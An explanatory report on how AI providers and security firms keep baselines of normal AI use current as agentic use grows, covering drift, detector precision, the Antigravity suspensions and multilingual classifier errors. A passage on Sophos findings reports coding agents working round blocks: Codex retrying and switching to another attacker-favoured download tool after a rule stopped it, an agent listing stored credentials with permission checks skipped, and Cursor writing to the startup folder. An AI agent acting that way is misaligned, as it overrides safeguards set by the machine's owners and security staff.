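# Keeping a definition of normal AI use current as legitimate usage evolves

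## What "normal AI use" means and who relies on it

Companies that run large AI models look for uses they forbid partly by comparing each account's activity with a description of normal use. Employers and security firms monitor staff and software in much the same way. The description is based on past activity, so it goes out of date. A new way of using AI looks unusual at first even if no rule forbids it, and the provider may block the earliest adopters, move them to a weaker model or close their accounts. Keeping the description current means noticing that ordinary use has changed, deciding whether the change is acceptable, and revising the stored examples and written rules that the detectors rely on.

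An account may run an AI agent all night. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps with little human input, in what is called an agentic workflow. The app developer Blahunka (2026) timed one such night to the second in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*. One session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, managed the work and wrote no code itself. For each new feature of a note-taking app, it started a fresh agent, approved that agent's plan, passed the finished work to two AI reviewers, and merged the change once the agent had fixed the problems they found. Eleven features took 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, and the agents spent the rest waiting. In a provider's logs, this would look like an account that stays active for more than fourteen hours with hardly anyone typing and launches one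 agent after another in bursts with long silences between them.

In 2024 an account that ran a coding agent overnight would have stood out in almost any log; Claude Code did not exist until February 2025. Even in July 2025 Anthropic treated such use as unusual. When it announced weekly usage limits, the company wrote that some of the tool's biggest fans ran it around the clock, that it wanted to enable such uses, and that "a few outlying cases are very costly to support" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By April 2026 Anthropic was offering scheduled agent runs as a feature. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a sample instruction that begins "Every night at 2am". Anthropic labels the feature a research preview, and its launch does not show how many accounts work this way, but it does show that the company no longer regards a busy account at 2 a.m. as odd in itself.

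### Three senses of normal

Anthropic's 2025 announcement was confusing about what counted as "normal" use. In a statement to the technology news site VentureBeat, the company contrasted the "normal patterns" of most users with account sharing and reselling access, both of which break its rules. In an email to subscribers, it also named round-the-clock use, which broke no rule but strained capacity. "Normal" therefore excluded some behaviour because the rules forbade it and some because it was rare and expensive.

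An AI use can be normal because it is frequent, because the rules permit it, or because an observer would expect it of a particular user. Frequency can be measured by counting. Permission depends on the provider's rules and the law. *Legitimate use* is whatever these allow, and *misuse* is whatever the rules forbid, regardless of how common either is. Expectation depends on what the observer knows about the user, such as their job, their past activity or an agreement they have signed.

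Asking for voting advice is rare but permitted. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%. A detector based on rarity alone would flag more voters seeking advice than people trying to interfere with the vote.

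Forbidden use can be too common to count as a statistical oddity. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This is a count, not a share of all accounts, and the grounds for the bans include breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries as well as harmful requests. If a company based its picture of ordinary use on raw traffic without first removing such accounts, it would include their activity in that picture.

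Use that is normal in the other two senses can be abnormal in the third, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a bookkeeper's account, used for years to draft letters, suddenly runs a coding agent until dawn. Many accounts do this and no rule forbids it, but it might mean that someone has stolen the password. Conversely, requests that would look alarming from almost anyone else can be normal for a professional security tester. Providers have begun to include this third sense in their rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 names two programmes, for cybersecurity and for the life sciences, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Below, *verified access* refers to arrangements like these, which loosen restrictions for users who have proved their identity, employer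 or purpose.

### Who keeps a definition, and for what

AI providers need a definition of normal use to enforce their usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) binds everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through another firm's software. A Safeguards Team runs the detection and monitoring. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. Rijo compared this text with the 2025 version, under which the company acted if it "learned" of a violation. Enforcement based on suspicion relies more on whatever raises the suspicion, which at this scale is usually an automatic detector, though the new wording does not prove that the company's practice changed. The same revision added that running into an automatic block does not by itself indicate a violation.

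Employers and security firms keep their own definitions of normal AI use, both for people and, increasingly, for the software agents that act on their behalf. They want to catch stolen credentials, leaks of company data and programs whose behavior has changed. An employer knows its workers' roles and hours, which gives it a large advantage over an AI provider in applying the third sense of normal. Its rules also differ from the provider's. For example, a hospital may forbid staff to paste patient records into a chatbot even if the provider allows it. Because a definition of normal AI use depends on who is observing and what rules they apply, one organization can't simply adopt another's.

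### Two kinds of detector

An *anomaly detector* uses past activity to build a *baseline*, a statistical picture of ordinary use, and scores new activity by how improbable it would be under that baseline. Activity that is improbable enough is labeled an *anomaly*, which means only that it is rare. A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that developers train on examples of allowed and disallowed content to detect whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted area.

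Both need a *reference set*, the stored, labelled examples of use from which developers build and test them. Both produce *flags*, automatic marks on a request, session or account that lead to human review, a block or some other measure. One such measure is *fallback*, in which the provider sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A *false positive* is a legitimate use that got a flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that really are misuse:

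precision = flagged misuse ÷ (flagged misuse + false positives)

If reviewers look at 200 flagged accounts and find misuse in 50, precision is 25%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that precision changes whenever the proportion of misuse in the stream changes, even if the detector stays the same. An influx of harmless new users can therefore make an unchanged detector look worse.

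The two approaches miss different things, as a comparison published by Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that sorts conversations into topic clusters so that analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. Like an anomaly detector, Clio starts from what people do rather than from a list of forbidden things, though it groups activity instead of scoring it for rarity. Across clusters, its ratings of concern correlated with those of the company's existing classifiers at 0.71, which is broad agreement but leaves room for many exceptions. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs (because of the personal information in them), programmers with questions about networking, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. They had also missed some harmful content when the user asked only for a translation. In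 September 2024, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search rankings. A classifier reading one conversation at a time could not have detected the network, because no single conversation broke the rules.

If its owners don't update an anomaly detector, its baseline stays the same while users move on, and it at first flags each new kind of legitimate work as an anomaly. Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in the detection of pandemic misinformation in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*. They noted that anomaly detection often assumes that anomalies are rare and of a known kind, whereas the ones they tracked were new and quickly became dominant. Their older example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches. It was over 90% accurate at its launch in 2008 but later made errors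 of more than 100%, in part because its update procedure neglected new search terms. Constant relearning is also risky, because the detector absorbs whatever people feed it. Suprem and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and that hostile users taught to repeat slurs.

A safety classifier judges a request the same way however common it is, so growth alone does not make it outdated. It becomes outdated when the examples it was built on no longer cover how people use AI. It then misses new forms of misuse and flags new legitimate work that resembles an old forbidden example. Better training on old data can't fix this. Suprem and colleagues imagine a model that makes no errors on a fixed, curated dataset. Even that model would have learned nothing about material that appeared later, and its accuracy there would be unpredictable. A classifier can also become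 outdated immediately when the provider rewrites the rules and some of the labels in the reference set become wrong.

### Input drift and concept drift

Statisticians have a compact way to separate these changes. Let *x* be a use of an AI system, as the detector records it, and let *y* say whether that use is misuse (1) or legitimate (0). How often each combination occurs is a joint probability, which splits into two factors:

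P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x)

P(x) is the mix of uses, such as how much of the traffic is letter-writing and how much is overnight coding. P(y | x) is the probability that a use of a given kind is misuse. *Input drift* is a change over time in P(x), and *concept drift* is a change over time in P(y | x). The literature uses these terms more loosely. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions call any change in the joint probability "concept drift", and that many authors call a change in P(x) alone "virtual drift" or "covariate shift". Security researchers have adopted the same distinction, for instance in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a review of methods for spotting attacks on software-controlled machinery.

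The growth in overnight use of coding agents is an example of input drift. Running an agent at 2 a.m. was legitimate in July 2025 and still is, but it is now more common. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives a commercial example, a business whose customers gradually come from different social groups. The paper calls such drift "pure" only when P(y | x) stays exactly the same, and real cases are often impure. For example, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company wrote new controls for autonomous physical actions while Claude was taking on longer and more independent work.

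One example of concept drift is a campaign worker's request that Claude write a speech urging people to vote for a candidate. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited promoting any particular candidate or party, so the request was misuse. That ban also hindered legitimate work, and when Anthropic narrowed it in 2025, the same request for an honest campaign speech became legitimate. A classifier trained on the 2024 labels would still flag the speech, and a test against the 2024 reference set would still score that flag as correct. Rijo later reported that Anthropic had removed a ban on personalised vote targeting from the policy text in November 2026.

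P(y | x) can change even when the rules don't, because a detector never records everything that matters. Suppose 1,000 requests a week ask for help scanning a company's network for weak points, 900 from people authorised by the owner and 100 from intruders. The detector receives the same kind of text each time, so P(y = 1 | x) is 0.10. If the intruders' share grows to 300 in 1,000, the probability rises to 0.30, although the rules and the text of the requests are the same. Barboza and colleagues call a change in a hidden common cause "confounder drift". In their medical example, if patients arrive more severely ill, a treatment will seem to work less well even though its effect on any given patient is the same. They add that when the hidden cause is unobserved, nobody can tell from the data alone that the underlying mechanism held steady. For AI providers, the hidden cause is usually who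 is asking and why. Verified access is useful to them partly because it lets them record some of that information.

Some types of drift are harder to notice than others. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that a change in P(x) can be detected without labels, whereas a change in P(y | x) typically requires labelled cases, so someone has to find out which uses were misuse. A provider can see in its logs that more agents are running at night, but someone has to investigate to find out that more of the network scanners are intruders. A rewritten policy is the exception among concept drifts, because the provider knows when it takes effect. Cerqueira and colleagues would class such a change as abrupt, and the spread of overnight agents as gradual, because old and new habits coexist while it happens.

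### From alarm to update

Keeping the definition current is a cycle that starts when a new use appears and detectors flag it. Analysts then work out whether usage as a whole has shifted or a few unusual accounts are causing the alerts. If usage has shifted, someone must judge whether the new use is legitimate, because a use can be common without being permitted. That judgement is used to update the reference set, the detectors and, if they proved unclear, the written rules. Appeals and complaints from people the system flags then show where the update went wrong, and the cycle repeats.

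Anthropic says it revises its usage policy each year in response to its models' new capabilities and what customers report. Overnight agents went from "outlying cases" to a scheduled feature in less than nine months.

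## How legitimate AI use changed from 2024 to 2026

According to Anthropic, most use of Claude in mid-2025 was still conversation between a user and an assistant. A year later, people, many of them not programmers, were handing whole jobs to agents. Nearly all the measurements of this change come from the companies that sell the models. The figures do not separate permitted from forbidden use, so they describe legitimate use only because most use is legitimate.

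### Longer runs at the extreme, little change in the middle

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed timings. It measures turns in Claude Code, each running from when the model starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

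Turn length is only a rough measure of how independently an agent works, because it also depends on how fast the model is and how ambitious the request is. The timings cover only interactive sessions in one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

The median turn length barely changed that winter, but the longest turns, which are the ones anomaly detectors flag, became much longer. A detector built in early October to flag every turn longer than 25 minutes would have flagged fewer than one turn in a thousand at the time. By January, more than one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, so the same detector would have flagged a larger share of turns. The number of users was also growing, which would have increased the number of flags even if the share had stayed the same.

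A rule that flags any single turn in the longest thousandth would also eventually flag almost every experienced user. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, so a user with 750 sessions has had about 3,000 turns. If that user's habits are average and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one turn in the longest thousandth is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Experienced users also let Claude Code act without approval more often. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That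 seems plausible, but the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day, so the gap may partly reflect the kind of person who uses the tool that much.

OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) examines use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile were averaging about 71 hours of agent work a day, counting agents that ran in parallel, up nearly 88% since 7 April. Outside the company, the median user still ran Codex only occasionally, while daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% among organizational accounts and 50% among individual ones. Inside OpenAI, though, the lower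 percentiles grew proportionally faster than the top, so median use can grow too.

Ordinary users have also been handing over larger jobs. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the monthly share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. For requests of an hour or more, it rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The sample was 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the paper warns that the estimates are directional rather than exact. The measure also depends on each user's largest request, so it would rise if people simply sent more requests of the same kinds as before.

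Staff at AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while roughly two thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time. OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' use, so these figures are a poor guide to a typical workplace today, though they may be a reasonable guide to what a provider's logs will contain later.

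### Old tasks done in a new way

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports that sort conversations by work task, using O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The March 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample of 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February, drawn from Anthropic's chat product, Claude.ai, and its API, which customers use to connect their own software to the model. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24% in November 2025.

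Several things contributed to that fall. Coding was moving from the chat window to Claude Code, whose traffic the report counts under the API. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, so some of the change could reverse with the school calendar. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. In the API, however, the ten most common tasks grew from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February. A single baseline for chat and the API would hide the fact that usage was becoming more varied in chat but more concentrated in the API.

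Almost all of the tasks had appeared in an earlier sample, and the share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks barely moved from 49%. That share had been 36% in early 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). The measure is cumulative, so it can level off but not fall. In terms of input drift, P(x) had changed mostly because people did familiar tasks in different proportions.

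That conclusion depends on how uses are categorized, however. O*NET's categories describe human work, so a programmer who asks a chatbot to repair one function can end up in the same category as one who sets five agents to repair a whole codebase overnight. In June 2026, Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing the same kind of output across products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, an agent product for general work, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how much the user left to the model, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, which suggests that the product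 matters more than the model.

Anthropic's analysts wrote that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI, and that "our methods for studying Claude's economic impacts have had to adapt". Earlier reports relied on seven-day samples. The new system samples continuously, which shows hourly patterns, and uses a new classifier to label what each conversation produced. Johnston and colleagues expect similar measurement problems more widely. They think that counts of active users, chats and messages may become less informative, and they suggest tracking running time, task complexity and the number of agents at work instead.

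Agentic work, such as work done with Codex, can look rare if a baseline counts users but normal if it counts tokens, the small pieces of text in which providers measure a model's work. Among individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days before mid-June 2026, fewer than 1% had used Codex, but it accounted for 16.5% of the output tokens. Among organizational accounts, Codex had 17.3% of the users and 63.3% of the tokens.

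OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many providers, so its data does not depend on one company's products. Its *State of AI* covers more than 100 trillion tokens and also reports a rise in agentic use and a surprisingly large amount of creative roleplay. In 2026 the trade blog SaaStr reported that agents were overtaking humans in OpenRouter's token counts. The blog added that an agent's turn includes tool definitions and other background text that a person's chat message does not. Token counts therefore overstate how many separate jobs agents are doing.

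### Who the new users are

Claude Code was designed for programmers, but its users increasingly come from other fields. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary. It was told not to treat coding itself as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts would count as a lawyer. The classifier assigned an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and related jobs were still the largest group, and the fastest-growing occupations outside that group were management, sales and legal.

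These newcomers did nearly as well as the professionals. Among sessions that added or changed code, people in software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Verified success requires both a classifier's judgment that the person achieved their aim and hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than job title. The agent typically took about five actions per prompt when the classifier rated the person a novice at the task, and twelve when it rated them an expert, with roughly five times as much text. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can be an expert in this sense without having programmed, so long chains of automated actions are a poor sign that someone is a software engineer.

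The kind of work also shifted over the same seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions. Operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. A model assigned these categories by reading transcripts. Anthropic checked some of them against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. Occupation is harder to confirm this way.

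OpenAI reports much steeper growth in the same direction. It says the number of Codex users who were not developers grew 137-fold among individual accounts and 189-fold among organizational ones between August 2025 and early June 2026. These multiples are large mostly because there were so few such users at the start. In another 2026 post, OpenAI put knowledge workers at about 20% of Codex users, with developers still the largest group. The researchers classified people by what they had mostly asked for in the 30 days before 11 June and applied that label to their earlier activity, so someone who began with code and later moved to spreadsheets would count as a non-developer throughout. The Next Web pointed out that every figure comes from a company with a financial interest in the product.

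On Claude.ai, by contrast, newcomers lowered the average complexity of requests. People who had just signed up used it for personal matters in 44% of conversations, compared with 38% for those who had joined a year earlier. The tasks most typical of new accounts included writing haikus and checking sports scores, while long-standing users were more likely to bring research or manuscripts. Anthropic notes that the comparison leaves out people who tried Claude a year ago and gave up. Anthropic was thus gaining chat users with simpler requests and agent users with more elaborate ones at about the same time, so a detector could not make the same allowance for all new users.

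### Growth by country and language

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. Twelve of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest were in Asia. Compared with the first half of 2025, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan.

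Microsoft attributes part of this surge to better performance in local languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese, 20 points below its English score. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. GPT-5 was also much better in Korean, and South Korean use jumped after its release. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but new national policies and a wider choice of products arrived in Japan over the same period, and nobody has separated their effects. The usage figures also count people by country and don't show which languages they type in.

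Microsoft bases the estimates on its usage records, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the figures for some countries without enough data are regional averages. Russia and Iran are both on Microsoft's list of the fifteen fastest growers, so their places on it are less reliable than Japan's.

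A provider's traffic can remain uneven even as AI use grows worldwide. The 20 countries with the highest Claude use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in the previous report. Claude's users are still very diverse. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that when the company invited them to interviews in December 2025, people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A provider's baseline can therefore contain very few examples of a language that is entirely ordinary for the people who speak it.

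On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Because GitHub receives work from several companies' agents, this count is a useful check on Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about their own products, though Microsoft says it covers only a fraction of AI-assisted programming.

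### What the logs leave out

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it built the product. It cannot do so for agents that customers build on its API, because each request arrives separately and Anthropic has no reliable way to group requests into sessions. It therefore based its study of agent autonomy on 998,481 individual tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. This sample overrepresents agents that make hundreds of small calls. Anthropic also could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether a person checked the result later in the customer's own software. Several of the clusters it rated riskiest looked like security tests. It estimated that 73% of the calls had some human involvement, but its manual checks suggested that this was too high.

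The expertise study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and the figures for Codex running time exclude batch scripts. Agents that start on a schedule overnight may therefore not appear in these statistics at all.

Privacy rules hide some of the earliest adopters of new AI uses. To protect individuals, Anthropic's system in the autonomy study automatically dropped any cluster with too few customers or tool calls, so analysts could see a new use only once enough people had taken it up. A detector that scores single accounts has no such minimum, so it can flag the first few users of a new method months before published statistics include the method.

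Outsiders have little data to check any of this against. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real use, that their reports often address the labs' own questions, and that public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude usage, but its own staff still collected the data. Published figures also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the heaviest Codex users at OpenAI nearly doubled their daily agent hours in about nine weeks, yet in mid-November Anthropic still listed its Economic Index page as last updated on 26 June.

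## Why new legitimate uses set off alarms

Anomaly detectors commonly score a session or account by taking the negative logarithm of its probability under the baseline:

score(x) = −log₁₀ P(x)

A pattern seen in 1 in 100 past sessions scores 2, and one seen in 1 in 10,000 scores 4. A pattern never seen before would score infinity, so developers usually give unseen activity some very small probability, which still puts it at the top of the scale. The provider then flags everything above a chosen threshold. Because reviewers' time is limited, it may set the threshold to catch the most extreme 0.1% of accounts.

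The formula doesn't measure purpose. An account that runs a coding agent all night would score just as high if the agent were stealing passwords. The user may never notice a flag that leads to human review, but an automatic block stops the agent overnight, and the user finds out in the morning.

New uses also tend to push accounts over the threshold in large groups. Most unusual accounts have little in common. One person may work through the night before a deadline, and another may paste in a whole novel. But people who adopt the same new tool use the AI in similar ways, so if one of them scores above the threshold, thousands of others probably do too.

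### How precision falls when misuse has not changed

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to misusers, and its detector flags 150 of those. It also flags 0.1% of the ordinary accounts, or about 1,000. Reviewers get about 1,150 flags, of which 150 are correct, a precision of 13%. Low precision is common when misuse is rare. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that screens text for harm, calculated that at a false-positive rate of 3.2% only one flag in five would be correct.

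Now 20,000 of the ordinary accounts start using long-running agents, and half of them cross the threshold, which adds 10,000 flags. The remaining 979,800 ordinary accounts produce about 980 flags, and the detector still catches 150 of the 200 misusers. The total is about 11,130 flags, so precision is 1.3%.

But the provider may catch far fewer misusers in practice. At ten minutes a case, reviewing every flag used to take about 190 hours and now takes more than 1,850. If the staff can review only 1,150 cases and pick them at random from the flags, they will find about 15 misusers instead of 150. If the provider blocks flagged accounts automatically, 10,000 customers will lose access because they adopted a new tool.

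The provider could raise the threshold, but how many misusers it would then miss depends on how far their scores are above the agent users' scores. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. The average agent user then scores at the old threshold, since half of them cross it, and the average misuser scores about two thirds of a standard deviation higher. To get back to 1,150 flags, the provider has to raise the threshold by about 1.6 standard deviations.

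| | Before agents | After 20,000 accounts adopt agents | After raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers flagged (of 200) | 150 | 150 | 36 |
| Agent users flagged | – | 10,000 | 1,114 |
| Other ordinary accounts flagged | 1,000 | 980 | 1 |
| Total flags | 1,150 | 11,130 | 1,151 |
| Precision | 13% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The workload is back to normal, but the detector now misses 164 misusers instead of 50, and nearly all its flags are still on agent users. If the provider raised the threshold until agent users had the same 0.1% chance of a flag that ordinary accounts had at the start, the detector would catch only one or two of the 200 misusers. These results depend on the assumed curves. If misusers' scores were much more extreme than agent users', raising the threshold would miss fewer misusers.

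### Coding agents and endpoint security

Security software on office computers already has this problem with agents. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines the detection rules that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex set off on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Sophos sorted the alerts by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and counted unique machines rather than individual alerts.

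Among the rules that block an action, 56.2% of the hits involved access to credentials, such as stored passwords, and 28.8% involved execution, or running code. Another 4.1% came from a protection that stopped agents from running programs with a low global reputation, though none of the programs Sophos examined appeared malicious. Among the rules that silently record activity without blocking it, 38.5% of the hits involved evasion, 34.0% command and control (traffic an intruder uses to steer a hijacked machine) and 11.1% execution. Sophos published only these shares, not absolute counts, and did not say how many machines ran agents without any alert, so the figures don't show how often an agent triggers a rule.

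The most common credential rule fires when a program decrypts the login data a browser has stored. One trigger was GStack, a popular pack of extra skills for coding agents. Its browsing skill uses PowerShell, a Windows command language, to decrypt browser data so that the agent can automate a browser session. Sophos considers this use almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to fire.

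In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website with certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and a rule blocked it. The agent tried several variations, then switched to a different tool that attackers also often use, which another rule blocked. Sophos notes that changing methods after a block once distinguished a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

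These rules describe specific actions rather than measure rarity, but they worked well because ordinary staff almost never did those things. Few office workers decrypt their browser's password store from a command line. Once agents do it for them, a rule that flags this action becomes less precise, as in the invented example. Sophos says rules that once fired almost exclusively on malicious activity are now firing on benign agents, though it says the shift is not yet large.

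Some of the agents' behaviour was worrying in its own right. One agent listed the credentials stored in Windows while running with a setting that skips all permission checks. Cursor tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm what the script was for. Sophos concludes that its engineers should adjust some rules to recognise known agents but leave other rules unchanged, because the actions they catch are risky whoever performs them.

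A detector can also misclassify people as AI agents. Akamai, a web security company, describes a model that distinguishes human visitors from AI agents by their mouse activity. Agents move directly from one point to the next, often pausing for two to three seconds while they process the page. Most of the people the model misclassified as agents had opened a page, clicked one link and left.

### The Antigravity suspensions

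In February 2026 Google suspended developers who had connected OpenClaw, an outside agent, to its coding platform, Antigravity. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs commands and handles files for its user. Some subscribers, including people on the $250-a-month AI Ultra plan, had given OpenClaw their Antigravity login so that it could use the Gemini models included in their subscription. They began to lose access without warning around 12 to 14 February, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026).

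By Monday 23 February the complaints had become a public controversy. Varun Mohan, the Google DeepMind engineer who runs Antigravity, wrote on X that Google had seen "a massive increase in malicious usage of the Antigravity backend". He said this had badly degraded the service and that the company had needed to cut off these users quickly. VentureBeat reported that he also acknowledged some of them had not known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access as far as Google's capacity allowed. According to PiunikaWeb, Mohan also said that Google had blocked accounts that mostly did not use the Antigravity product itself, and that in many of them over 90% of the traffic came through a proxy.

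Mohan said that users had lost access only to Antigravity and could still use Gmail, YouTube and other services. Some users disputed this, saying that Google had disabled their whole accounts or blocked their access to its command-line coding tool. The blogger DeepakNess (2026), in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*, also cited a user who reported losing an entire Google account after connecting only Gmail to OpenClaw. These are individual reports, and nobody has shown how many accounts were affected.

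Google's support staff were strict at first. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one user posted a reply in which support confirmed that the user had tested OpenClaw with Antigravity credentials. Support said the case fell under a "zero tolerance policy" and that Google could not reverse the suspension.

On 27 February Google reversed the suspensions. Antigravity's official account announced that it was welcoming back everyone restricted for using third-party tools, and promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. Staff on the forum called the reversal a "system-wide automated unban". Google kept the ban on third-party tools, however. Its revised FAQ, which DeepakNess reproduced, names Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as tools that people may not use with an Antigravity login. Google advises anyone who wants to use an outside agent to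 connect it to Gemini with an API key instead.

Google had a reasonable case for acting. Heavy use by some subscribers was slowing the service for others, and Google's terms prohibited using Antigravity "in connection with products not provided by us". If that rule applied, the use was misuse, and flagging it was not a false positive. But "malicious" implies an intent to do harm, and Mohan had already said that some users did not know about the rule. The same agent could do the same work legitimately through an API key. The dispute was therefore partly about what a subscription entitled people to, which can't be determined from an anomaly score.

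Users also disagreed about whether the rule had been clear. In the *Account Restricted Without WARNING* thread, one user accepted that the terms now ruled out third-party tools but questioned whether they always had. Another called it a grey area, because Google publishes the code of its command-line tool, including the credentials that OpenClaw reused. A third said OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login by default, without the user's knowledge.

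Another complaint shows how hard it is for users to work out why they were flagged. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, the developer vrbarros reported running several chats at once in the official program and suspected that Google's system had mistaken this for bot activity. After vrbarros mentioned a browser extension that tracked usage limits, Google's representative replied that the extension counted as forbidden third-party software and that the system had flagged it accurately. The developer's original theory may have been wrong, but Google published no evidence to settle it. The developer later wrote that the problem was solved.

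Google's "malicious" label remained on record after the suspensions ended. The OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, repeats the label and classes the users' activity as misuse that harmed the service. It does not distinguish people who ran a forbidden tool by mistake from people who meant harm. A detector trained on a reference set built from such records would learn to treat the two groups alike.

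### Languages with few examples

A baseline built from a million conversations might contain only fifty in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. If one in a hundred Amharic conversations is about a tax form, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of the fifty is, so the next ordinary tax question would probably look unprecedented. The detector can't distinguish a use that is new from one that its sample missed.

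Safety classifiers are trained mostly on English examples, and their scores in other languages can be too high or too low. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. One classifier had not been trained on Portuguese, Dutch or Polish. It flagged 58% of the harmless Portuguese sentences, one of its worst results, but only 39% of the Dutch and 41% of the Polish, its two best. Its typical score for a harmless sentence ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, but the cut-off was 0.5 in every language.

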